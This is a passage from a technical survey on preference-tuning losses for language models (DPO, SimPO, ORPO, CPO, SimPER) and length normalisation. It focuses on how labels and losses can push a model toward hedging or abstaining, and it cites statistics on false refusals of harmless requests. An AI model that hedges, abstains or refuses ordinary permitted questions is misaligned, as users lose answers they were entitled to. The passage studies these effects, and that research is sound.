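The answer key then shows whether a preference for abstention is a problem. The table describes two invented datasets, each with 200 pairs in which one reply answers and the other abstains. In each dataset, raters chose the abstention 120 times.

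| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed answer was right, and raters chose it | 60 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Committed answer was wrong, and raters chose the abstention | 90 of 110 | 66 of 110 |

In dataset B, raters chose the abstention 60% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, so the labels encourage abstaining on everything. In dataset A, raters clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their labels still favor more caution than may be apparent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those labels correspond to *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 1.50, with abstention in place of hedging, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 68%. Whether that is too cautious depends on what the model is for. The auditor can use the same table for hedging by choosing pairs in which both replies give the same answer and only one hedges it.

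Finding the cause takes an experiment, because counts show only associations. The auditor can prepare four versions of an answer (right and plain, right and hedged, wrong and plain, wrong and hedged), send them to the same people or models that label the real data, and compare the results with the ordering in *One Bias After Another*. The auditor should add hedges, stock openers and filler one at a time to separate their effects.

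The test pairs can contain unintended clues. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, needed sound and harmful advice matched for length and hedging, so they generated the two replies in separate passes. A model that writes both at once may deliberately contrast them, adding differences in style that a reward model can exploit. Their results also show why small datasets are worth auditing. After fine-tuning on 1,000 medical pairs with the harmful reply marked as chosen, a reward model preferred harmful advice in 87.6% of test pairs, up from none. DPO on the same pairs increased the corresponding language model's preference for harmful advice less, from 24.8% to 66.8%.

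It is also worth testing whether a reward model can predict the labels from only the first 40% of each reply, on prompts where the answer comes after that point. If it can, the auditor should read those openings and see what the chosen ones have in common.

When the audit finds a bias, the developer can relabel the pairs or add new ones that work against it. The new pairs should include some where a plain right answer is chosen over a hedged right one and some where a hedged wrong answer is chosen over a plain wrong one, because pairs that only penalise hedging would teach a model to sound certain. The new labels need the same audit, including the check on commitment. Although Liang and colleagues' grounding labels showed almost no preference for hedging, the LLaVA models tuned on VLFeedback pairs with those labels still described less of each image.

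## Choosing an objective with or without a reference model

Developers can choose between two kinds of loss for preference tuning. Some losses, such as DPO, compare the model with a frozen copy of itself. Others, such as SimPO, ORPO and CPO, all from 2024, use only the current model's probabilities. The choice could matter for hedging because a model may already be quite likely to write stock phrases such as "It depends on several factors" before preference tuning, and the two kinds of loss treat such phrases differently.

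### What the reference model does in DPO

DPO's implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so every response has a reward of zero, even a stock phrase that the model is already likely to produce.

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −4 to an evasive reply and −9 to a direct one, making the evasive reply about 150 times as likely. Raters chose the direct reply. After some training, the direct reply rises to −7 and the evasive one falls to −6. Their log-ratios relative to the starting model are +2 and −2, so DPO now gives the direct reply the higher reward, and the pair counts as correct for ranking accuracy. But the model is still 2.7 times as likely to give the evasive reply. DPO keeps training on the pair, but its loss doesn't measure which reply is more likely.

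### Three losses without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) \;-\; \gamma\right)$$

The first two terms inside the brackets are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Dividing by |*y*|, the number of tokens in a response, keeps long responses from scoring lower just because of their length. The coefficient β scales the rewards, and γ is the target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. In the main experiments, β was 2.0 or 2.5 and γ was between 0.3 and 1.6.

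Suppose the evasive and direct replies above each have five tokens, β is 2 and γ is 1. Before training, the rewards are −3.6 for the direct reply and −1.6 for the evasive one, so the direct reply's reward is 2 lower when it should be 1 higher. SimPO weights each pair by σ(γ − *d*), where *d* is the chosen reward minus the rejected one, which gives this pair a weight of 0.95. After the training described above, the rewards are −2.8 and −2.4, and the weight is still 0.80. It falls to 0.5 only when the direct reply is about 12 times as likely as the evasive one.

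If the raters had chosen the evasive reply, the weight would have started at 0.27, because that reply was already ahead by more than the margin. With DPO, the weight starts at 0.5 in both cases. SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's current habits. By this arithmetic, it should be good at removing an evasive habit that raters dislike and should do less to strengthen one they like. This argument rests only on the formula and covers only replies that appear in the pairs.

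ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, uses the typical probability of a token in the response, *p*(*y*), which is the exponential of the average log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The second term compares the odds of the two responses. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, so a developer can apply ORPO to a model that has had no separate fine-tuning stage. CPO, contrastive preference optimization, also includes a supervised term but scores responses by total log-probability:

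$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$$

| Loss | Score of a response | In place of the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Change in total log-probability | (keeps it) |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | A fixed target margin |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the typical token probability | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response |
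| CPO | Total log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response |

The supervised term in ORPO and CPO counteracts a known weakness of DPO, which can reduce the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses as long as the rejected one falls further. But it also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, whatever the rejected one looks like. If many chosen responses are evasive, this could reduce accuracy. When Shuieh and colleagues marked "no answer" as the chosen reply in most of their data, supervised fine-tuning lost far more accuracy than DPO did. They did not test ORPO or CPO, so we don't know how much accuracy those methods would lose.

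### What Meng and colleagues gained by dropping the reference

On eight H100 processors, SimPO cut the running time of a Llama 3 training run by about 20% and peak memory per processor by about 10% compared with DPO. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match the memory saving if the developer ran the reference model separately, before the main training. This is easy with a fixed set of pairs because the reference log-probabilities never change.

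Meng and colleagues mainly argued that training should reward the same measure the model uses to generate text. Among the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The direct and evasive replies above become such a pair after some training. This mismatch can't arise with SimPO, because its reward is the average log-probability. But that reward still doesn't exactly match how a model generates text by sampling, since the model draws one token at a time and doesn't compare the averages of whole responses. Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2, one of their main benchmarks.

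On that benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's replies to 805 prompts against its own, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer replies. SimPO had the highest corrected win rate in all four main settings, 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points above the best alternative. Its largest gain over DPO was 6.4 points, and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical prompts. The strongest model, built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, rose from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2. In September 2024 it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous replies.

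These are all judgements of preference. Meng and colleagues also ran tests with answer keys, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the ranking there was quite different. In the table, "Base" is a Mistral model they fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" is one its developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

| | Base: win rate | Base: GSM8K | Instruct: win rate | Instruct: GSM8K |
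|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4% | 28.1% | 17.1% | 40.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 21.8% | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 22.2% | 32.1% | 35.3% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 42.2% | 24.5% | 36.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 33.1% | 23.8% | 38.7% |

In the Base setting, SimPO raised the win rate by 13 points and DPO raised it by 7, but both lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark by about 6 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term protected its accuracy. That would also fit CPO's result, but ORPO and CPO both reduced accuracy in the Instruct setting. The drop is not evidence of hedging, because a model can lose points on GSM8K by abstaining, by reasoning badly or by writing its answer in an unexpected format. Meng and colleagues mention the training data and settings and a possible mismatch in prompt format as causes.

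They also warn that SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. With careful tuning, they saw no such collapse, and the divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

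DPO follows from an objective with a penalty for divergence from the reference model. SimPO had no comparable derivation until Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, gave one. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a model maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its responses varied:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

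The entropy *H* is the average of −log π(*y*|*x*) over the model's responses. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same response, 0.50 for one that splits 80 to 20 between two responses, and 0.69 for an even split. The coefficient α sets the size of the bonus.

The remaining steps are the same as for DPO. The optimal model and the reward it implies are

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi^{*}(y \mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x)$$

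As before, *Z(x)* cancels, and the probability of preferring *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> becomes

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x) - \alpha\log\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

This derivation gives the preference term of CPO. To reach SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün divide each log-probability by the response's length and subtract a margin, and they describe both steps as empirical additions that don't follow from the theory. The derivation therefore explains how a loss can work without a reference model, but not why SimPO gets better win rates than CPO.

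DPO's optimal model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. The optimal model for the reference-free objective uses only the exponential, as if the reference had given every response the same probability. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, likewise note that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference. Dropping the reference gives the labels more influence, whether or not they favour evasion. Suppose a model can reply only directly or evasively and evades 80% of the time, while raters prefer the direct reply six times in ten. With β = 1, the optimal model with a reference still evades 73% of the time. With α = 1, the optimal model without one evades 40% of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer evasion. If the model instead starts by evading 20% of the time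 and raters prefer evasion six times in ten, the figures are 27% with the reference and 60% without.

A real model can produce far more than two replies, and most of them are nonsense. A uniform reference gives a random string of tokens the same probability as a sensible reply, so only a very low reward keeps such strings rare. Preference pairs contain little information about these strings. In practice, SimPO starts from a fine-tuned model and changes it in small steps, so it never gets close to the optimum under a uniform reference.

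### Where training without a reference failed

SimPO is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether the maximum-entropy objective would also work online, where the model writes new responses throughout training and a separate reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Some runs had the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, and others had an entropy bonus divided by summary length. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

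Every maximum-entropy model quickly over-optimised at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, whatever the size of the bonus, although training with the divergence penalty works well at that rate. At 10<sup>−7</sup>, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was also stable at that rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at both 10<sup>−7</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and never beat its starting point, although it remained stable at 10<sup>−6</sup> with the divergence penalty.

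Çağatan and Akgün trace the difference to how the two terms respond as the model drifts from the reference. The divergence penalty grows and pulls the model back. The entropy bonus does not, because it grows whenever the model produces text to which it assigns low probability. In their runs, the bonus rose during over-optimisation and shrank during stable training. They also reversed its sign to reward *less* varied output. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10<sup>−6</sup>, which supports their explanation, but did not prevent it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

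Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance. The contrast between the penalty and the bonus is more convincing, since the middle-sized model failed at all six bonus sizes tested. The experiments are evidence of over-optimisation in general, measured by rewards, divergence and win rates, but not of a drift towards stock hedges in particular. An entropy bonus should, if anything, discourage a model from giving the same evasive reply every time.

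Offline SimPO did not show the same failure, even though it shares the theory. A low learning rate can't be the whole reason, because one of the SimPO configurations for Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO. Çağatan and Akgün point first to the fixed data, since the model never trains on strange text of its own making. Their other explanation concerns the margin. The difference between DPO's two implicit rewards can be written as

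$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The second logarithm never changes during training, so it acts as a separate target margin for each pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average of this target margin over each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range. A single fixed margin like SimPO's might therefore have much the same effect as the reference model.

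However, batch averages can hide large differences between pairs. For the direct and evasive replies above, the quantity is −5, and with the labels reversed it is +5. A batch with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would average zero. A fixed margin is a poor substitute for the reference in exactly those pairs where a stock reply competes with a rare one, and Çağatan and Akgün agree that a fixed margin can't adapt to individual pairs. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments support the claim that it isn't sufficient, since DPO over-optimised in them even with a reference model.

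### How much the choice of loss matters

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats older ones, but the authors may have tuned their own method more carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by testing eight losses with the same two training stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning, and searching over settings for each loss.

The losses discussed here produced similar results. On TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO won 91.6% of its comparisons, DPO 91.2% and ORPO 90.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 21.5%, ORPO 20.9% and DPO 19.0%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. On six sets of mathematics problems with answer keys, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 30.2% with DPO, 29.7% with ORPO and 28.9% with SimPO, up from 22.2% before preference tuning. The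 order was the same at 14 billion parameters, though DPO and ORPO were nearly tied.

Whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair mattered more than whether it uses a reference model. DPO, SimPO and ORPO all compare them. Four other losses raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one independently. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, those four scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on Arena-Hard.

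ORPO's supervised term, which replaces the reference model, also seems to work better as a separate fine-tuning stage. In its original form, applied directly to an untuned Llama model, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then ran ORPO without its supervised term, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the term after the separate fine-tuning gave only 13.4%.

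Reference models did help when there was little supervised fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data, and with 1% to 5% of the full 208,000 examples, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, gave the best results. From about 10% onwards, all the losses came close to their full-data scores. The experiment doesn't show why a reference would help most with so little data, when the model has learned less that is worth preserving.

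Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found much larger differences. Li built OXRL, a framework in which every method uses the same code and data, and used it to train Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions. The table gives the share of test problems with a correct answer in the required format.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
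|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The training technique also differed, because the 7B runs updated only a small set of added weights, while the smaller models in the table had all their weights updated. However, the choice of technique made little difference in a check at 3B.

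The 7B result is weaker than it looks. With 1,319 test problems, chance in which problems were chosen could alone produce a gap of 2 points. The order also depends on the grading. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer in a reply, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, and IPO and KTO also beat SimPO. SimPO's lead therefore came from giving answers in the expected format, not from solving more problems. Format also explains the strange results at 3B. SimPO scored only 6.9% there, but the flexible rule found correct answers in 40.6% of its replies, so the model had not largely stopped answering.

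Li's settings for SimPO were also unusual. β was 0.1, compared with 2.0 or more in Meng and colleagues' experiments, and γ was 0.5. The loss has a target gap in average log-probability equal to γ divided by β, which was 5 per token in Li's runs and at most 0.8 in Meng and colleagues'. A gap of 5 means that a typical token in the chosen response has to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected response. Few pairs can reach that, so the loss kept pushing the model to widen the gap on nearly all of them. Gorbatovski and colleagues' search on mathematics selected a much higher β of 20. Li's experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a well-tuned SimPO depends on model size.

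Another set of runs compared 20 preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. But ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, and CPO reached 51.4%. Reference-free losses ranked both highest and lowest, so the missing reference model can't by itself explain SimPO's poor result. The choice of method also had little effect beyond the training task. The five methods that Li compared differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems.

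### Which loss to choose, and what is known about hedging

None of these studies counted hedges or measured answer rates. The closest measure is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), which compared how often tuned LLaMA-7B models refused harmless requests on safety grounds. A vague answer would not count as a refusal. On three sets of instructions, DPO's rate was between 0.4% and 2.2% and ORPO's between 0.4% and 1.7%, so removing the reference model made no clear difference. But on the two sets of harmful prompts least like the training data, at a low sampling temperature, the ORPO model complied with 39% and 50%, and the DPO model with 13% and 3%. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO's supervised term caused the higher compliance.

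While tuning a model with PPO, an online method that penalizes divergence from the reference model, they also saw false refusals rise steeply once the divergence exceeded 6, and they set the penalty to keep it below that. They noticed this while choosing settings, not in a controlled experiment, and the threshold probably depends on the model and the data. But it gives a developer who trains without a reference model a reason to keep a copy of the starting model, to measure how far training has moved the model from it.

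The way the maximum-entropy runs failed is a strong argument for using a divergence penalty in online training. For offline training, DPO is the safer default when the model has had little supervised fine-tuning or the developer lacks the resources to search for good settings, and it needs little extra compute if the reference log-probabilities are computed in advance. SimPO is worth trying when the model is already evasive and an audit has shown that the labels reliably favour direct answers, because it keeps a high weight on pairs that favour the direct answer until the model finds that answer more likely than the evasive one. If the labels favour evasion, the same weighting is a risk, because the model's existing habit of answering directly offers less protection. ORPO and CPO depend even more on the quality of the chosen responses, because they train the model to imitate them.

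A simple experiment could test whether SimPO removes evasive habits faster than DPO. It would train copies of one starting model on the same audited pairs, one with each loss, and tune the hyperparameters for both. It would measure the answer rate and the accuracy on answered questions before and after training.

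## Normalising for response length

DPO and CPO score a response by a sum over its tokens, while SimPO and ORPO use an average. Hedged replies are usually longer than direct ones, and much of the extra length consists of stock phrases whose words are easy to predict. An average can therefore favour a vague paragraph over a short correct answer.

### What averaging corrects

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers a reply's total or leaves it unchanged. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token reply totals −100 and a 200-token reply totals −200, although the model predicts the tokens in both equally well. Dividing each total by the reply's length gives −1 for both.

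When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, replies mostly became longer, even though sums favour short replies. They attribute this to pairs in which the chosen reply is the longer one. Its sum starts far below the rejected reply's, so the loss stays high until training has greatly raised the probability of the long reply's tokens. This inflates the probability of long sequences, and the model trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive text.

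The table gives their results for two Mistral models. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include the correction for length, and response lengths are comparable only within a benchmark.

| | AlpacaEval 2: win rate | AlpacaEval 2: length | Arena-Hard: win rate | Arena-Hard: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Base, no normalisation | 11.9% | 2,345 | 9.4% | 851 |
| Instruct, SimPO | 32.1% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
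| Instruct, no normalisation | 19.1% | 2,067 | 16.3% | 679 |

Replies were 22% to 26% longer without normalisation in three of the four cases. In the fourth they were 6% shorter, yet the win rate still fell by 13 points, so verbosity can't be the only problem.

Meng and colleagues also looked at pairs whose chosen reply was the shorter one, as it would be if raters picked a direct answer over a hedged one. After training on sums, the chosen reply in these pairs still tended to have the lower average log-probability. This is expected from the formula, because the shorter reply usually has the higher sum from the start, so the loss is already small and training changes little. SimPO raised the chosen reply's average above the rejected one's in these pairs too, though the comparison favours SimPO because it trains on the average directly.

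DPO lies somewhere in between. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the initial handicap for long replies, because every reward starts at zero. But the changes still add up over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 200-token reply gains 2 and a two-token reply gains 0.02. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", which is true only before the first update. (Its experiments used a version of DPO that does divide by length.)

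### A direct and a hedged answer under both scores

In this invented example, a question has a two-token direct answer with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.2. A 20-token hedged reply has two content tokens at −1.2 each and 18 stock tokens that average −0.15. The last column gives the SimPO loss for the pair with β = 2 and a target margin of 1.

| Reply | Tokens | Sum | Average | Loss if raters chose it |
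|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 2.03 |
| Hedged | 20 | −5.1 | −0.255 | 0.75 |

The direct answer has the higher summed log-probability, but the hedged reply has the higher average per token. SimPO's rewards are twice these averages, which gives −1.4 for the direct answer and −0.51 for the hedged reply, a difference of 0.89. The loss also includes a margin of 1. If raters chose the direct answer, the loss is −log σ(−0.89 − 1) = 2.03. If they chose the hedged reply, it is −log σ(0.89 − 1) = 0.75.

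The two labels also require different amounts of training. The pair is 0.11 short of the margin when the hedged reply is chosen and 1.89 short when the direct answer is chosen. Making the direct answer more likely can't close the larger gap by itself. Even if the model became certain of both tokens in the direct answer, that answer's reward would be zero and the hedged reply's would still be −0.51, so training would also have to make the hedged reply less likely.

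Real text shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) measured the average log-probability of responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, under two base models, and found that tokens in longer responses were on average easier to predict. Meng and colleagues' results agree. In their SimPO model, the rank correlation between a reply's length and its average log-probability was 0.34, about the same as before preference tuning. It was 0.59 after DPO and 0.82 after SimPO without normalisation. So averaging overcorrects somewhat, giving long replies a small advantage in place of a large handicap.

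### How hard training pushes each token

SimPO's gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta s\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t})\right)$$

where *s* is the pair's weight, the sums run over the tokens of each response, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Every token therefore has a coefficient of β*s* divided by the length of its response. In DPO the coefficient is β*s* for every token, whatever the length.

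If raters chose the hedged reply in the example, *s* is 0.53, so training pushes each token of the direct answer down with a strength of 0.53 and each token of the hedged reply up with a strength of 0.053. If they chose the direct answer, *s* is 0.87, so training pushes each of its tokens up with a strength of 0.87 and each token of the hedged reply down with a strength of 0.087. In both cases, training pushes each token of the two-token direct answer ten times as strongly. Normalisation thus makes training act more strongly on short answers relative to long ones, whether or not raters prefer them.

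The effect is probably most important at the token where the two replies diverge. Suppose the direct answer starts with "Seven", which has a probability of 30%, and the hedged reply starts with "Based", which has a probability of 37%. (The hedged reply's other 17 stock tokens then have log-probabilities of −0.1.) The first token largely settles whether the model answers or hedges. When the hedged reply is preferred, SimPO mostly makes "Seven" less likely and does little to make "Based" more likely. Some of the lost probability will go to "Based", but some may go to "Nine" or to the start of a refusal.

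Averaging can also hide a large change at such a token. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), Im, Danieli and colleagues measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability in Llama 3.1 8B. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in a response typically fell by about 10. If only the opening token of a 200-token reply fell by 10, the average would drop by just 0.05, but the model would be about 22,000 times less likely to write the reply.

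### Whether averaging makes a model hedge

None of this shows that SimPO teaches models to hedge. SimPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so a stock phrase that appears in none of them doesn't affect the loss. When a hedged reply does appear, its high average log-probability per token lowers the loss only if raters chose that reply. If they chose the direct answer, the high average leads to a larger update against the hedged reply.

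A high average also doesn't reliably predict what a model will write, because the probability of sampling a reply depends on the sum. In the example, the direct answer has a probability of 25%, and that exact hedged wording has a probability of 0.6%. The sum for one reply doesn't measure how often the model hedges either, because replies that start with "Based" have a combined probability of 37% and many of them may be hedged. A developer has to sample replies and count the hedged ones to measure that.

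Averaging can increase hedging only if something else favours hedges, most obviously the labels. If raters often chose hedged replies over short direct ones, averaging would make training lower the probabilities of the direct answers' tokens unusually strongly, and the model might then hedge on other questions too.

Hedging could also increase even if the data contains no hedged replies, because training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of replies outside it. If each pair contains a right and a wrong answer and the probability shifts to a stock hedge, the model will hedge more, even though every preferred response was a correct, committed answer. This could happen with summed losses too.

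There is better evidence that normalisation helps models learn from short chosen replies. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned reasoning models on pairs in which the chosen solution kept to one line of thought and was usually much shorter than the rejected one. Before tuning, Qwen3-8B used 4,724 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and its accuracy was 91.4%. It used 4,495 tokens after DPO, with 91.8% accuracy, and 2,908 after SimPO, with 93.6%. The two methods differed much less on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which used 4,273 tokens after DPO and 4,049 after SimPO. But when the pairs covered only the text after the point where the original solution changed direction, that model used 2,691 tokens after normalised training and 4,428 after DPO.

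Peng and colleagues attribute DPO's weak effect to its sensitivity to length. If the log-ratio of a 4,000-token rejected solution falls by only 0.005 per token, the sum falls by 20. At β = 0.1 that widens the margin by 2, which reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.12. The loss could therefore be nearly minimised before the model's behaviour has changed much. But besides normalising for length, SimPO removes the reference model and adds a margin, so normalisation may not account for all of the difference between its results and DPO's.

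A direct test of the effect on hedging should compare DPO with a version that divides the same loss by response length. It would use three sets of preference pairs built from the same factual questions. The first set would prefer direct answers to hedged replies, and the second would prefer the hedged replies. In the third, both replies would commit to an answer and only the correct one would be preferred. The test would then measure the answer rate, accuracy when answered and the number of hedges on new questions. If the answer rate fell further with normalising than without it on the same labels, normalising would be at least partly responsible. Repeating the test with direct answers padded to the length of the hedged ones, for instance by restating the question, would show whether the cause was length or wording.

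### Length-normalised DPO

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, introduced the version of DPO that such a test would need. With ρ(*y*) for the log-ratio of a response, as before, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\rho(y_l)\right)$$

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) repeats the usual reason for length normalisation, which is that the summed log-ratio tends to grow with length and so favours needlessly long replies. Ahrabian and colleagues found that models trained with normalised DPO wrote shorter replies and that the method was less sensitive to its settings. At their best settings, though, DPO, normalised DPO and SimPO performed about equally well.

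Other results are mixed. When Meng and colleagues added normalisation to DPO, the corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for the Base model but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for the Instruct model. They point out that the Base model's training pairs had a strong length bias, whereas chosen and rejected replies were about equally long in the Instruct model's pairs. That explains why normalisation didn't help the Instruct model, but not why its win rate fell by 5 points. Dividing by length also changes the scale of the rewards and the balance between pairs of short replies and pairs of long ones, and either could have caused the drop. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, also reports significantly worse results on two benchmarks after adding normalisation. It argues that a model should maximise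 the total reward of a reply, and that averaging maximises the reward per token instead.

Normalised rewards are much smaller than summed ones, so β has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts a summed β to a normalised one by averaging the two response lengths in each pair and multiplying β by the median of those averages. A summed β of 0.05 becomes 5 if the median length is 100 tokens. The two losses then agree when both responses in a pair have 100 tokens, but they differ greatly for short answers. The coefficient for each token of a two-token answer, before the pair's weight, is 0.05 with summing and 2.5 with averaging. Developers who mix short factual questions into a dataset of long replies should therefore check the labels on the short ones especially carefully.

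A β of 5 seems to be a common choice. *When Data is the Algorithm* used it for seven of eight models, and Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Limite 1B* for a one-billion-parameter maths model. Their chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After 140 updates of 128 pairs each, accuracy had risen on three of seven maths tests, by up to 5.7 points, and fallen on the other four, by up to 4.9 points. These changes result from the whole preference stage, so we can't tell from them how much normalisation contributed. The lost points could also reflect either wrong answers or missing ones.

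Like ordinary DPO, normalised DPO improves on SimPO by not giving a hedged reply a higher starting score for being easy to predict. However, it still pushes each token of a two-token reply ten times as hard as each token of a twenty-token reply.

### SimPER and a penalty on lost probability

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed β, the margin and the reference model. Their loss uses only *p*(*y*), the typical token probability that also appears in ORPO:

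$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\,p(y_w) + p(y_l), \qquad p(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)\right)$$

In the invented pair, *p* is 0.50 for the direct answer and 0.77 for the hedged reply, so the loss is 0.28 if raters chose the direct answer and −0.28 if they chose the hedged one. Each token's coefficient is *p*(*y*) divided by the response's length, which gives 0.25 for the direct answer and 0.039 for the hedged reply. The coefficient for a rejected response shrinks as the response becomes less likely, which should make it harder for training to drive a short answer's probability towards zero.

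Xiao and colleagues report that SimPER beat earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and had the best average rank across ten other benchmarks. On Mistral 7B, chosen responses also lost less probability than with SimPO. But the factor *p*(*y*) brings back some of the advantage of predictable text. The hedged reply gets a push of 0.77 summed over its tokens and the direct answer only 0.50, whereas SimPO gives both the same total. If raters chose the hedged reply, SimPER would raise it more strongly than it lowers the direct answer. The loss also doesn't weight pairs by whether the model already ranks them correctly.

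Im and colleagues' remedy addresses probability that moves to replies outside the pairs. They add a penalty for changing the combined typical token probability of the two responses:

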